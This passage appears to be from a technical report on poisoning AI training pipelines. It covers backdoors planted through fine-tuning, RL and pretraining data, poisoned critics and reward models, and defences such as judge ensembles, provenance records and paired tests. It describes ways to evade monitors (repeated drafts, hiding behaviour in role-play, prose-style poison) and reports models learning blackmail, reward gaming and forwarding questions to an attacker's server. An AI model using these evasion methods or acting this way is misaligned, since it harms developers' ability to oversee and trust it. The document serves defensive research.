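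The choice of prompts also mattered. The student named Catholicism more than half the time after training on 5,000 answers to very open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, but less than 20% of the time after training on the same number of answers to moderately open-ended prompts. A story leaves more room for a teacher's preference to show than the answer to an arithmetic problem does, so a dataset of factual questions should be safer than one of creative writing. The experiments covered only short answers and supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

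Larger student models were no more resistant to the attack. With GPT-4.1 mini as the teacher and 30 public figures as targets, the attack succeeded for more of the figures on Gemma-3 27B than on the 4B or 12B versions.

It is unclear whether this is the same process as subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues traced subliminal learning to a single direction in the teacher's activations. But when Draganov and colleagues pushed a teacher's activations in such a direction instead of instructing the teacher, attack success mostly stayed below 20%. The teacher's answers openly praised the target in that test, so a preference may transfer less well when it is stated openly than when it stays hidden.

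### A screen that an attacker can practise against

The filters above were fixed, and the poison was not written to beat any particular one. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker that could adapt. They had Claude write fine-tuning examples intended to misalign a small research model and to get past a monitor resembling the ones Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by placing the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

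Balcells Obeso and colleagues deliberately made the contest one-sided, so their experiment does not show how often harmful data would pass a monitor that the data's author had never seen. The monitor is one of several defences at Anthropic, and nobody deployed the resulting models.

It does show that a screen is weaker if whoever writes the data can keep trying. Suppose a screen stops 99 out of 100 harmful drafts. If an attacker submits 300 independent drafts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 95%, and an attacker who learns from the rejections will need fewer. A misaligned model that writes training data could keep trying in this way if the developer's system returns rejected drafts for revision. Limiting the number of attempts would help, as would a second screen whose verdicts the model never sees. Banning fiction and role-play would stop this trick, but developers need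 such data to train models for legitimate creative work.

The screening model may itself be poisoned, since it too is trained on data. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of backdoors planted in a safety classifier through its fine-tuning data. The study examined when such a backdoor goes undetected by testers who can only send the classifier inputs and read its verdicts.

### Replacing the teacher instead of filtering its answers

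Filtering also fails when there is no attacker. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal research update from Google DeepMind, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in a version of Gemini that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Two of these traits, confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail people in a highly contrived test scenario, came largely from the teacher model that had written the fine-tuning answers.

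Having a different teacher answer some small sets of prompts removed both traits, but dropping those prompts from the data did not. The rest of the data was evidently enough to pass the traits on, so the new answers must have counteracted them. This suggests that a developer who distrusts a teacher should replace some of its answers with those of a trusted model, not just delete the suspicious ones. This may not work for every trait, because Engels and Nanda found that a third trait, negative emotion, depended less on the teacher.

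### Clean data that brings out a backdoor

Adding clean data weakened Phantom Transfer, but it can strengthen poison that has a trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 number sequences. Every prompt contained the same user name, which served as the trigger. The sequences contained no German. The teacher and student were both Qwen3-8B.

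A student fine-tuned on these sequences alone never answered ordinary questions in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 clean sequences, which the same model had written without the German instruction for users with other names or no name. A student trained on both answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the trigger name, and never otherwise. Training for just as long on the poison alone had no effect, so the extra training steps do not explain the change. Even with 20 times as much poison, students trained without the clean sequences answered in German at most 4% of the time.

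The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with Gemma-3-4b and in three experiments with other kinds of poison. The table shows how often the trait appeared when the trigger was present.

| Poison and trait | Student | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences, answers in German | Gemma-3-4b | 0% | 98.7% |
| Archaic bird names, 19th-century persona | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
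| Cheating on tasks, broad misalignment | Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled digits, wrong label | Small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The third row is the most relevant to safety. The poison consisted of answers that gamed a grading criterion, under a system prompt that asked for such answers. Developers use prompts like this so that the student will associate cheating with the request and behave well without it. Mixing normal answers under a normal system prompt into the training data made the student more misaligned when it was prompted to cheat, but did not change its behaviour under the normal prompt.

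Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model, and a stripped-down version shows how it works. Each poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a sequence) and the trigger (the name). Let *a* be the weight that the student gives the task as a sign of the trait, and *b* the weight it gives the trigger. The task takes up more of the text, so count it *s* times as strongly. To fit the poisoned examples, the student needs

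s × a + b = 1

Many pairs of weights satisfy this, and training tends to prefer small ones. The smallest are

a = s / (s² + 1) and b = 1 / (s² + 1)

If *s* is 3, the trigger's weight *b* is only 0.1, so a new question that contains the trigger but not the task will bring out just a tenth of the trait. Adding more poison doesn't change this, because the same weights still fit. But clean examples contain the task without the trait, so they push the task's weight *a* towards zero. *b* then has to rise to 1, which makes the trigger work on any question.

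This also explains why the clean data must resemble the poison. Unrelated instruction data does not contain the task, so it leaves *a* unchanged. In the experiments, such data did not produce the effect on its own and weakened the transmission of the trait. Phantom Transfer's main attack had no trigger, so clean answers to similar prompts could only contradict the poison.

A developer might check a suspicious batch by fine-tuning a test model on it and looking for bad behaviour. This test would have found nothing wrong with the German sequences, and the developer's own clean data could then have activated them. The test can sometimes work, since Gemma-3-4b did learn to answer in German when trained on 100,000 poisoned sequences and no clean ones, reaching 74% in one run. A safer test would train on the batch both alone and mixed with clean data of the same kind. But the developer would still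 have to include the trigger in the test questions without knowing what it is.

### Clean reinforcement learning that rewards the poison

Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference training almost eliminated a backdoor planted in fine-tuning. The effect depends on what the clean training rewards. In experiments by Lai and colleagues, forwarding questions to an attacker's server earned a higher reward than honest work, so clean reinforcement learning strengthened the backdoor.

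Qwen3-8B forwarded no training questions in the first 144 steps of the 600-step reinforcement learning run, but it forwarded nearly all of them by step 300. A developer who inspected the model before the run or during those first 144 steps would have seen nothing wrong. Lai and colleagues also planted a version triggered by a stock instruction found in many multiple-choice datasets. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B forwarded about 30% of unfamiliar questions with the trigger and none without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 forwarded about 73% with the trigger and 7% without it.

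The server could also act as a teacher. In one experiment, it added a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer to its correct answers, with a request to copy it. The student, Qwen3-8B, copied the recommendation, and the reward for the correct answer reinforced both. On 103 new questions about 3D printers, the student mentioned the brand 68% of the time, up from 7%, even when it did not contact the server. When the server supplied insecure code instead, the share of insecure code in the student's own answers rose from 6% to 72%, compared with 2% for an unpoisoned student.

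The advertising attack failed on Claude Haiku 4.5, which identified the request as an attempt to make it promote a product and refused. That protection is narrow, because the model still forwarded questions to the server.

Lai and colleagues gave the attacker favourable conditions. The server had the correct answer to every training and test question, and the training environment let the student contact an outside address. Blocking outside connections during training would stop the attack. It's also unclear how much poisoned data the attack needs. An appendix puts the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data below 1%, but according to the main text, 2% was too little and the successful run used more.

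Existing monitors mostly missed the problem. Llama Guard 3, a filter for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 sampled transcripts, but none of those 13 involved the server. Claude Haiku, prompted to audit transcripts, was right about only one of the 22 it flagged. Forwarding a question looks like ordinary tool use, so a reviewer has to check where the tool calls go.

### Backdoors planted in pretraining

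An attacker with no access to post-training can still put text on the web. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and other institutions, tested whether such text could plant a backdoor that survives post-training. The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, using fine-tuning, DPO, and GRPO on automatically checked tasks, all without poisoned data. The backdoor made the agent run a program from the attacker's server when the trigger was present.

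The table gives attack success after all the clean training, measured as *Pass@32*. The agent responds 32 times to each of about 1,000 prompts, and the attack succeeds on a prompt if at least one response contains the malicious command.

| Trigger | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string of characters | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Clean DPO and GRPO hardly affected the backdoor. With the file path as the trigger, the attack success rate on the largest model was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned models never produced the malicious command and were as capable as clean models. Testing the model straight after pretraining would not have helped much to detect the backdoor either, because attack success was low until clean fine-tuning taught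 the model the chat format.

Sanderson and colleagues may have got a different result because their backdoor made the student answer harmful requests, which safety preference training penalises. The clean data of Hu, Hu and colleagues trained the agent to be safe in conversation and to complete command-line tasks, but never penalised the malicious command. Clean training may therefore remove a backdoor only when it happens to penalise similar behaviour.

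Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if recording a fact about a computer system, were far more effective than imitation chat transcripts that showed the agent following it. On the largest model with the file-path trigger, Pass@32 was 92.7% for the prose documents and 3.2% for the transcripts. A filter that looks for chat transcripts in web text would therefore miss the more dangerous documents.

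Pass@32 makes the attack look more reliable than its success rate on a single attempt would, since a Pass@32 of 92.7% is compatible with a single-attempt rate as low as 8%. That rate may be enough for an attacker who needs one success among thousands of users. But a student trained by a poisoned critic learns from the average of many scores, so a bias that appeared in only one score out of 12 would have much less influence.

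A share of 0.1% is also about half a million documents, based on Hu, Hu and colleagues' figure of 2,500 documents for a share of 0.0005%. That is far more than most attackers could place. With 2,500 documents, the rare string still triggered the backdoor on 1.4% of prompts, or about 14 prompts. That result comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave 0.8%. Random variation between runs was large even at 0.1%, where one run scored 20.0% and the average of three was 10.5%.

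The study did not include a learned critic. Its backdoor produces a fixed command, and Hu, Hu and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour would survive. A judge's score is also a short, fixed output, so a rule that gives full marks to text containing a trigger might be just as durable. A subtle preference spread across many judgements is less like anything they tested. The trend with model size is worrying, but it covers only models up to 4 billion parameters, much smaller than most critics in current use.

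### Can a weaker teacher pass on a backdoor?

Developers sometimes use a small, cheap model to write or label data for a larger one. Baumgärtner and colleagues showed that small critics can steer larger students, as did Hu, Koyejo and Potts. But a backdoor is harder to pass on than a general tendency, because the student must learn both the behaviour and the condition that triggers it.

The most direct evidence comes from a second experiment in *Phantom Transfer*, in which Gemma-3-12B was the teacher and the much stronger GPT-4.1 was one of four students. Draganov and colleagues told Gemma to favour Reagan when rewriting the Alpaca prompts and to favour Catholicism when answering them. After filtering out open references to either, they mixed 25,000 of these examples with 25,000 clean ones. All four students became more likely to name Catholicism as their favourite religion when the question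 mentioned Reagan. The backdoor survived both paraphrasing and filtering by a judge that knew about the attack.

The trigger was imprecise, since mentioning the United States also increased the answers naming Catholicism, though less than mentioning Reagan did. The attack worked much less well when the researchers swapped the two subjects, making Catholicism the trigger and Reagan the favoured subject.

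This is good evidence that a weaker model can pass a preference on to a stronger one, and that an attacker who controls both the prompts and the teacher's instructions can make the preference conditional. But it is one study of one weak teacher, and the teacher had no backdoor of its own. The researchers linked the trigger to the behaviour in the dataset by changing Gemma's instructions.

A teacher with its own backdoor would behave normally on prompts without the trigger, so the student might learn nothing unusual from its answers. When Clarke and colleagues removed the trigger from their poisoned number sequences, the student no longer learned to answer in German, even with clean data added. A developer who distils from a backdoored teacher may therefore be fairly safe if the trigger never appears in the prompts. The developer loses that protection if the attacker chose a common phrase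 as the trigger or can contribute prompts.

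## Using several critics so that one cannot decide

A developer can limit what any one critic teaches a student by having several critics assess each output and combining their verdicts. One reason to do so is that the developer cannot rely on filters or later training to remove what a poisoned critic has taught. How well the approach works depends on the rule for combining verdicts and on whether an attacker who reaches one critic also reaches the others.

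### Mean, median, minimum and majority

Suppose three critics score answers from 1 to 10, and an answer needs a 7 to enter the training data.

| Case | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One poisoned critic promotes a weak answer | 6, 6, 10 | 7.3 | 6 | 6 | Fail |
| One poisoned critic sinks a good answer | 8, 8, 1 | 5.7 | 8 | 1 | Pass |
| Two poisoned critics promote a weak answer | 6, 10, 10 | 8.7 | 10 | 6 | Pass |

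If the critics' scores are averaged, a critic can gain influence by giving extreme scores, and a single 10 lifts the weak answer over the pass mark. The median and the majority vote don't depend on how extreme one outlying score is. Taking the minimum keeps a weak answer from passing even if two poisoned critics promote it, but it also lets any critic veto an answer. A poisoned critic could steer a student with that veto alone. GRPO compares the answers within a group, so marking down every answer that lacks some feature works as well as marking up those that have it.

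Averaging also protects less in GRPO than it seems to. In the earlier example of four equally good answers, a poisoned critic added 0.05 to the score of answer D. If two honest critics give all four answers 0.70, averaging cuts D's bonus to a third. But GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which also shrinks to a third, so D's advantage is still +1.73. Taking the median instead gives all four answers 0.70, so D gains no advantage.

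The median works this well only when the honest critics agree. If they give an answer 6.8 and 7.1, the poisoned critic can set the median anywhere between those two scores. Majority votes on pairs have the same weakness. Suppose two answers are equally good, and each honest critic picks one at random. In a vote of three, the poisoned critic's choice wins if at least one of the two honest critics agrees with it, which happens 75% of the time. With four honest critics, its choice still wins 69% of the time. Combining critics is therefore a better defence against a critic that approves bad answers than against one that favours some good answers over others.

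### Independent and shared causes of failure

The usual case for redundancy assumes that critics fail independently. If each of three critics has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two of them are is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Now suppose that half of the 10% comes from a shared cause, such as one base model or one rubric, which compromises all three critics together 5% of the time. For each critic's total risk to stay at 10%, its separate risk must be about 5.3%. The chance of losing the majority is then

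0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) = 5.8%

Adding critics hardly helps. If five critics were independent, at least three would be compromised 0.9% of the time. The shared cause raises this to 5.1%, and adding more critics cannot bring it below 5%. Reducing the shared risk helps more. If separate rubrics cut it from 5% to 2% while each critic's total risk stayed at 10%, at least two of three critics would be compromised 3.9% of the time.

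These figures leave out mistakes by honest critics, which also help a poisoned critic. Suppose honest critics misjudge 10% of answers, independently. A majority of three honest critics is wrong 2.8% of the time. If one of the three is poisoned and always votes for the wrong verdict, the majority is wrong whenever either of the others is wrong, or 19% of the time. That is nearly twice the error rate of one honest critic. A developer who doesn't know which critic is poisoned should still prefer the vote, since picking one of the three at random would give the wrong verdict 40% of the time.

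### Ensembles of reward models

One reason to combine reward models is to prevent *overoptimization*, where a student learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) was an early proposal to use ensembles for this purpose. One of its rules used the lowest score in the ensemble, and another treated variance among the scores as a sign of uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which describes these rules, concludes that ensembles reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

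The main evidence for that conclusion comes from *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built reward models of 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters and combined them in ensembles of five. They used the ensembles' scores to train two students, a 770-million-parameter model that wrote summaries and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 that held conversations. Separately, they used the ensembles to pick the best of several answers.

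Ensembles of reward models did better when their members were pretrained separately. In one test, where the largest reward models picked summaries, a single model's picks beat the original student's summaries 85.3% of the time, according to an even larger reward model. Five models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and five from separate runs raised it to 90%. The rule for combining scores mattered less, though the mean was usually best or close to it and the minimum was worse overall.

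But all the critics in the ensemble shared some mistakes. About 8% of the answers in the conversation data contained lists. After training on the ensemble's mean score, the student used lists in roughly half of its answers. Training on any one of three critics alone had the same result, so a strong enough preference in three of the five critics survived averaging. In another task, the students' summaries doubled in length. Nobody had planted these preferences, but a planted preference that most critics shared would also survive averaging.

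Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the mathematics behind this. Let each of J critics make errors with variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between two critics' errors. The error of their mean score then has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

Five critics with independent errors cut the variance to a fifth. If ρ is 0.5, they cut it only to 0.6 of its original size, which is what 1.7 independent critics would achieve. However many critics the developer adds, the variance stays above ρσ².

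The shared part of the error is also invisible in the scores. Suppose every critic gives an 8 to answers that praise a certain company. The answers may deserve an 8, or they may deserve a 6 and every critic adds 2 points. The scores and the level of disagreement are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the critics' scores alone can distinguish the two cases without further assumptions, so the developer needs some outside evidence of quality.

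They also tested six rules for combining five judges from three model families. A model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and the judges chose one. They did not train the model on these choices. On 120 test problems, the six rules picked a correct answer between 7.5% and 10.8% of the time, and none clearly beat the plain mean, at 10.0%. A perfect selector would have picked a correct answer about 37% of the time. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points. Neither this experiment nor the one by Eisenstein and colleagues included a poisoned critic, so both measure protection against accidental errors.

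### How often models make the same mistakes

Developers who want independent critics usually turn to models from different companies, but these models' errors are correlated too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more if they shared a company or architecture, but also if both were accurate, so better critics may be less independent.

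Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference was the majority opinion of 100 people per item. The number of independent votes that would be equally informative is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

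where k is the number of judges. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2. On three language datasets and a test of preference judgments, the figure stayed between 2.0 and 2.5.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time on the main dataset, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these items are ambiguous even to people, but on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

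Neither more varied judges nor a cleverer voting rule solved the problem. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the number of effective votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and established vote-weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges.

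A panel can still be worth having. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling online shopping data, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel beat each of its members. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. New prompts for the same model therefore added little, while a new family added more.

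Average correlation can also understate the worst case, where every model fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), although the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. With so few of these failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. No vote among the models could have given the right answer to those 17 problems. The models were solving problems, not judging solutions, but a judge that cannot solve a problem may also fail to recognise a wrong solution.

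Judges can share preferences as well as errors. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) examined how people and four judge models with 27 to 70 billion parameters chose between 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. A standard increase in the variety of sources cited raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 points with people and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the judges. Averaging the four judges would leave this bias at 6.5 points, more than three times the human level. The effect of the number of citations differed between judges, so averaging would partly cancel it. The people could open the cited sources and the judges could not, which may explain some of the difference between people and judges.

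All of these studies concern unintentional errors. There is no reason to expect poison that a supplier plants in one model's weights to appear in another supplier's model, so two judges with highly correlated errors could still be independent with respect to poisoning. Shared errors still matter because a student learns to exploit whatever the panel rewards, including mistakes that most critics make even when none is poisoned. They also reduce the number of poisoned critics needed to change the panel's decision on items where unpoisoned critics already tend to err.

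### Rewarding agreement

Some methods treat the consensus as a substitute for the truth. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to adjust the verdicts of ten judges so that their rankings of competing models moved closer together. On 100 prompts with human ratings, the judges' average correlation with those ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The team did not train a student on the adjusted verdicts. The method mainly removes biases specific to one judge, such as favoring its own answers.

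If one judge among ten were poisoned, the adjustment would treat the poison as another quirk and weaken its influence. If most of the judges had inherited the same poison, the adjustment would pull the unpoisoned ones towards it. Zhang and colleagues warn of the same problem with ordinary shared biases, such as a preference for long answers.

Consensus can also help decide which human labels to trust. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives more weight to labels on which annotators agree. This requires several people to label the same pairs. With three labels per pair, other annotators could contradict a lone attacker like the one Rando and Tramèr simulated, but labelling would cost three times as much. An attacker could still be rated reliable by labelling ordinary pairs honestly and giving false labels only on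 the few that matter.

### What theory guarantees for corrupted preferences

Other methods try to limit the damage from false preference data. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats false labels as rare outliers when fitting the reward model, so that a few labels that disagree with the rest don't distort it. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) uses two reward models to filter each other's training data, which gained up to 9.94 points on RewardBench when random noise had corrupted 40% of the labels. But Fu and colleagues' results with rDPO suggest that methods built for noise may do little against deliberate poison.

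Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove guarantees against a deliberate attacker who sees all the data and may then change up to a share ε of the pairs in any way, including both outputs and labels. The simplest version of the defence fits a reward model to the share 1 − ε of pairs that it explains best and ignores the rest. A more cautious version keeps a set of plausible reward models and looks for the student that does best under the model least favourable to it.

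The guarantee limits the gap between the resulting student's average true reward and that of a target student, such as the best possible one. How fast this limit shrinks as ε, the corrupted share, falls depends on *coverage*, or how well the data represents the outputs that matter. If the data covers every kind of output, the limit is roughly proportional to ε, so cutting the corrupted share from 4% to 1% reduces the limit to about a quarter of its original size. Under two weaker assumptions about coverage, the limit depends on the square root or the fourth root of ε, and the same cut reduces it to half or about 71% of its original size. In every case, some error may remain as long as there is any corruption.

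The proofs assume that the true reward is a simple weighted sum of known features, which is not how language models represent quality. They also assume that ε is known. A developer who sets it at 1% has no guarantee if the attacker controls 5%, and one who sets it at 20% throws away many honest labels, probably starting with those that express a minority view.

Backdoors fit the theory badly for two further reasons. First, a secret trigger appears almost only in the poisoned pairs, so coverage is poor for the prompts the attacker has chosen, with hardly any clean data to show how the student should behave on them. Second, the guarantee concerns average reward. If the trigger appears in one prompt in 1,000, a student that fails completely on those prompts loses only 0.1% of the possible reward and could easily satisfy the limit.

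### Which kinds of diversity stop which attackers

Critics can differ in their model family, training data, rubric and operator (the organisation or team that runs them). Each difference blocks a different way of poisoning all the critics at once.

| Critics differ in | Attacker this can stop | What can still reach them all |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | A supplier who poisons one model's weights | Public text or preference data that several suppliers use, a shared rubric |
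| Training data | An annotator or publisher who reaches one dataset | Poison in a shared base model |
| Rubric | An editor who alters one version | Poison in the weights, instructions copied from one version to another |
| Operator | An insider or intruder in one organisation | Models, data or software that both organisations obtained from one source |

Using critics from different model families also makes it harder for hidden traits to pass from critic to student, as Kim and Choi found. But models with different names may still share an origin. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. A developer therefore needs to trace each critic back to its base model. NVIDIA's critics, for example, include models built on Alibaba's Qwen.

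Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models separately and found that even different samples of one text collection made a better ensemble, which is encouraging for training critics on different data. But a publisher with many pages in that collection could still have reached all five models. Separate data also matters if the developer plans to merge the critics' weights, since merging dilutes a backdoor only if the critics don't share it.

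Separate rubrics are probably the easiest kind of diversity to add. A panel that shares one rubric can fail no matter how different its models are, as Ding and colleagues' three-judge vote did. Each rubric also needs a different author, because if one model writes them all, an attacker who controls that model controls every rubric.

Separate operators are the main protection against insiders, who might otherwise change every critic or the code that combines their scores. Shared software weakens this protection. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers an attacker who tampers with the training platform, and notes that developers have downloaded one open-source training library, TRL, more than 8 million times. A corrupted copy could affect even critics that differ in model family, data and rubric. Combining the scores also remains a single point of failure unless a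 second party can recompute the result from the individual scores.

Using more suppliers and operators also gives attackers more ways to compromise a critic. With three independent critics at 10% risk each, the chance that at least one is compromised is 27%. With the shared cause from the earlier example, it is 19%. Diverse critics therefore work better when their scores are combined by median or majority, which tolerate one bad critic, than by minimum, which lets one bad critic veto good answers.

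### Tests, proofs and human samples

Automated tests can supply the outside evidence that Afrin and Shihab call for, and they cost little to run once written. Chen graded every model by program, and the main comparison of 67 models cost about $111. A developer could require an answer to pass the tests before any critic scores it. A poisoned critic could then choose only among answers that pass.

Tests have errors of their own. An early version of Chen's grading program misread long answers and got one model's accuracy wrong by 26 points. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models answered incorrectly. Sometimes the models agreed with one another because the question was flawed, and a student trained on such a test would learn the flaw. Tests also can't catch problems they don't measure, which is how Guo and colleagues planted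 a backdoor using rewards that checked only the mathematics.

A formal proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only the cases someone thought of. A proof checker applies fixed rules and does not judge quality, so poisoned preferences cannot affect its result. But it confirms only that the proof establishes the written statement. Translating what the developer wants into that statement takes expert time and is rarely possible for qualities such as tact or political balance. An attacker who can edit the statement has the same kind of power as one who can edit a rubric.

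Developers still need people to judge those qualities. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice the estimate for the nine models' verdicts. People share biases too, and an annotator may be the attacker, but poisoning a model does not give an attacker control over the people who check it.

The time people need to find corrupted verdicts by rechecking depends on how rare those verdicts are. If a critic gives corrupted verdicts on 1% of answers, people who recheck 300 random verdicts have a 95% chance of coming across at least one. At five minutes each, that takes 25 hours. If the share is one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 checks and 2,500 hours, and they would still have to recognise the corrupted verdict. Proving that a panel's errors are small takes even more data. Afrin and Shihab tried this with 80 pairs of answers, but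 the limit they obtained on the errors was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise one would need about 100,000 pairs.

Models can save only part of this work. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, even the best correction for its bias cannot cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. Developers could also send people only the cases on which the critics disagree. That would find many of the errors that only one critic makes, but it would miss every error that all the critics share, so some of the cases people check have to be chosen at random.

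## Detecting a poisoned critic before, during and after training

Combining critics limits what a poisoned one can do, but the poisoned critic will keep influencing every student it scores unless the developer finds it. Finding it early also leaves less to undo, because only the critic is suspect until it has been used to train a student. After that, the developer also has to suspect the student and any data the student has written.

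### Records of data, weights and rubrics

A downloaded critic may contain malicious code that runs when someone loads the file, or a backdoor in its weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware scanners can look for the code. A backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers, so there is no code for a scanner to find, and the first defence is to know where the weights came from.

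A *provenance record* lists where each file came from, who changed it and when. For a critic, it should cover the base model, every dataset used in later training and each version of the rubric. It should also include a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The developer can then confirm that the critic in use is the one that passed its tests, which would expose an insider who swapped the weights or edited the rubric after the review. The record would also show whether two critics on a panel share a base model.

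But a hash cannot show that the original file was clean. A supplier of poisoned weights can publish a correct hash for them, and a critic can be misaligned even if nobody has altered its file. The records are most useful after someone finds a fault, because they show which students the critic has scored.

### Why comparisons alone cannot reveal a bias

The next step is to test the critic itself. A developer might have it compare many answers, then use statistics to work out whether it favours a certain feature, such as length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that the comparisons alone are not enough to determine this.

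They used a standard model of pairwise judging. Each answer has a quality θ and a feature x, which might be 1 for a wordy answer and 0 for a terse one. The higher the following sum, the more likely the judge is to prefer answer *a* to answer *b*:

θ_a − θ_b + c × (x_a − x_b) + κ

Here c is the judge's bonus for the feature, and κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first.

If the quality of every wordy answer rises by some amount and the bonus c falls by the same amount, the two changes cancel in every comparison, so every verdict is as likely as before. For example, suppose a judge with no position preference picks a wordy answer over a terse one 73% of the time, which means the quality difference and the bonus add up to 1. The wordy answer may be better by 1 and receive no bonus, equally good and receive a bonus of 1, or worse by 1 and receive a bonus of 2. Comparing it with a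 third answer doesn't help, because the wordy answer gets the same bonus in every comparison. The developer can, however, measure the position preference κ by swapping the order of two answers.

More data does not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues collected verdicts from four open judges with about 7 to 14 billion parameters. They shifted c by up to 1 in either direction, re-estimated the qualities each time, and checked how well the model fitted the verdicts. In all 48 sets of answers, the model fitted equally well at every value of c they tried, although the largest sets had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

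Any method that claims to remove the bias must therefore add an assumption, usually that the feature is unrelated to quality. When Xu and colleagues built answers for which this was true, the correction raised the share of the best answers that five cheap judges found by 20 to 32 percentage points. On a public set of summaries, where longer ones were better, it lowered that share from 52% to 43%. Xu and colleagues did not train a student on any of these verdicts.

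The same reasoning applies to a planted preference. If a critic favours answers that praise a certain company, its verdicts cannot show whether those answers are better.

### Paired versions and trusted labels

The ambiguity disappears if the judge sees two versions of the same content, one with the feature and one without. Both versions have the same quality, so θ cancels and the judge's preference measures c directly. Xu and colleagues tested this with the same four judges. With two versions each of eight answers, the verdicts were about 49,000 times (e^10.8) as likely under the best-fitting value of c as under the worst-fitting value within 1 of it. With 40 answers, the factor was e^172.7.

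Comparing paired versions also takes fewer answers. Suppose a critic adds 0.05 to the score of any answer that praises the company, and scores vary between answers with a standard deviation of 0.2. To detect the bonus at three standard errors, the developer would need about 290 unrelated answers with the praise and 290 without it. If the developer instead adds the praise to existing answers, and the change in score has a standard deviation of only 0.05, nine pairs are enough.

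This test assumes that the added text makes the answer neither better nor worse, which someone has to judge. It also measures only the features that someone thought to vary. A developer can list companies, political parties and writing styles to test, but is unlikely to include a secret trigger. Kim and Choi's check for hidden traits has the same limitation.

Trusted labels are the other way to supply the missing information. Xu and colleagues propose applying a bias correction only if the corrected verdicts agree with a few trusted labels at least as well as the original verdicts do. With five labels, this rule wrongly applied the correction in 2 of 6,000 trials. With ten or more it never did, but because the test used only 60 sets of answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%. The rule is better at blocking harmful corrections than at applying helpful ones. Even with 40 labels,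 it applied the correction in only 59% of the cases where length was a spurious feature.

Labels for testing a critic should come from the domain where it will be used. Otherwise, a rubric like those of Ding and colleagues could pass the test. People who had no part in building the critic should provide the labels.

### Logging rewards during training

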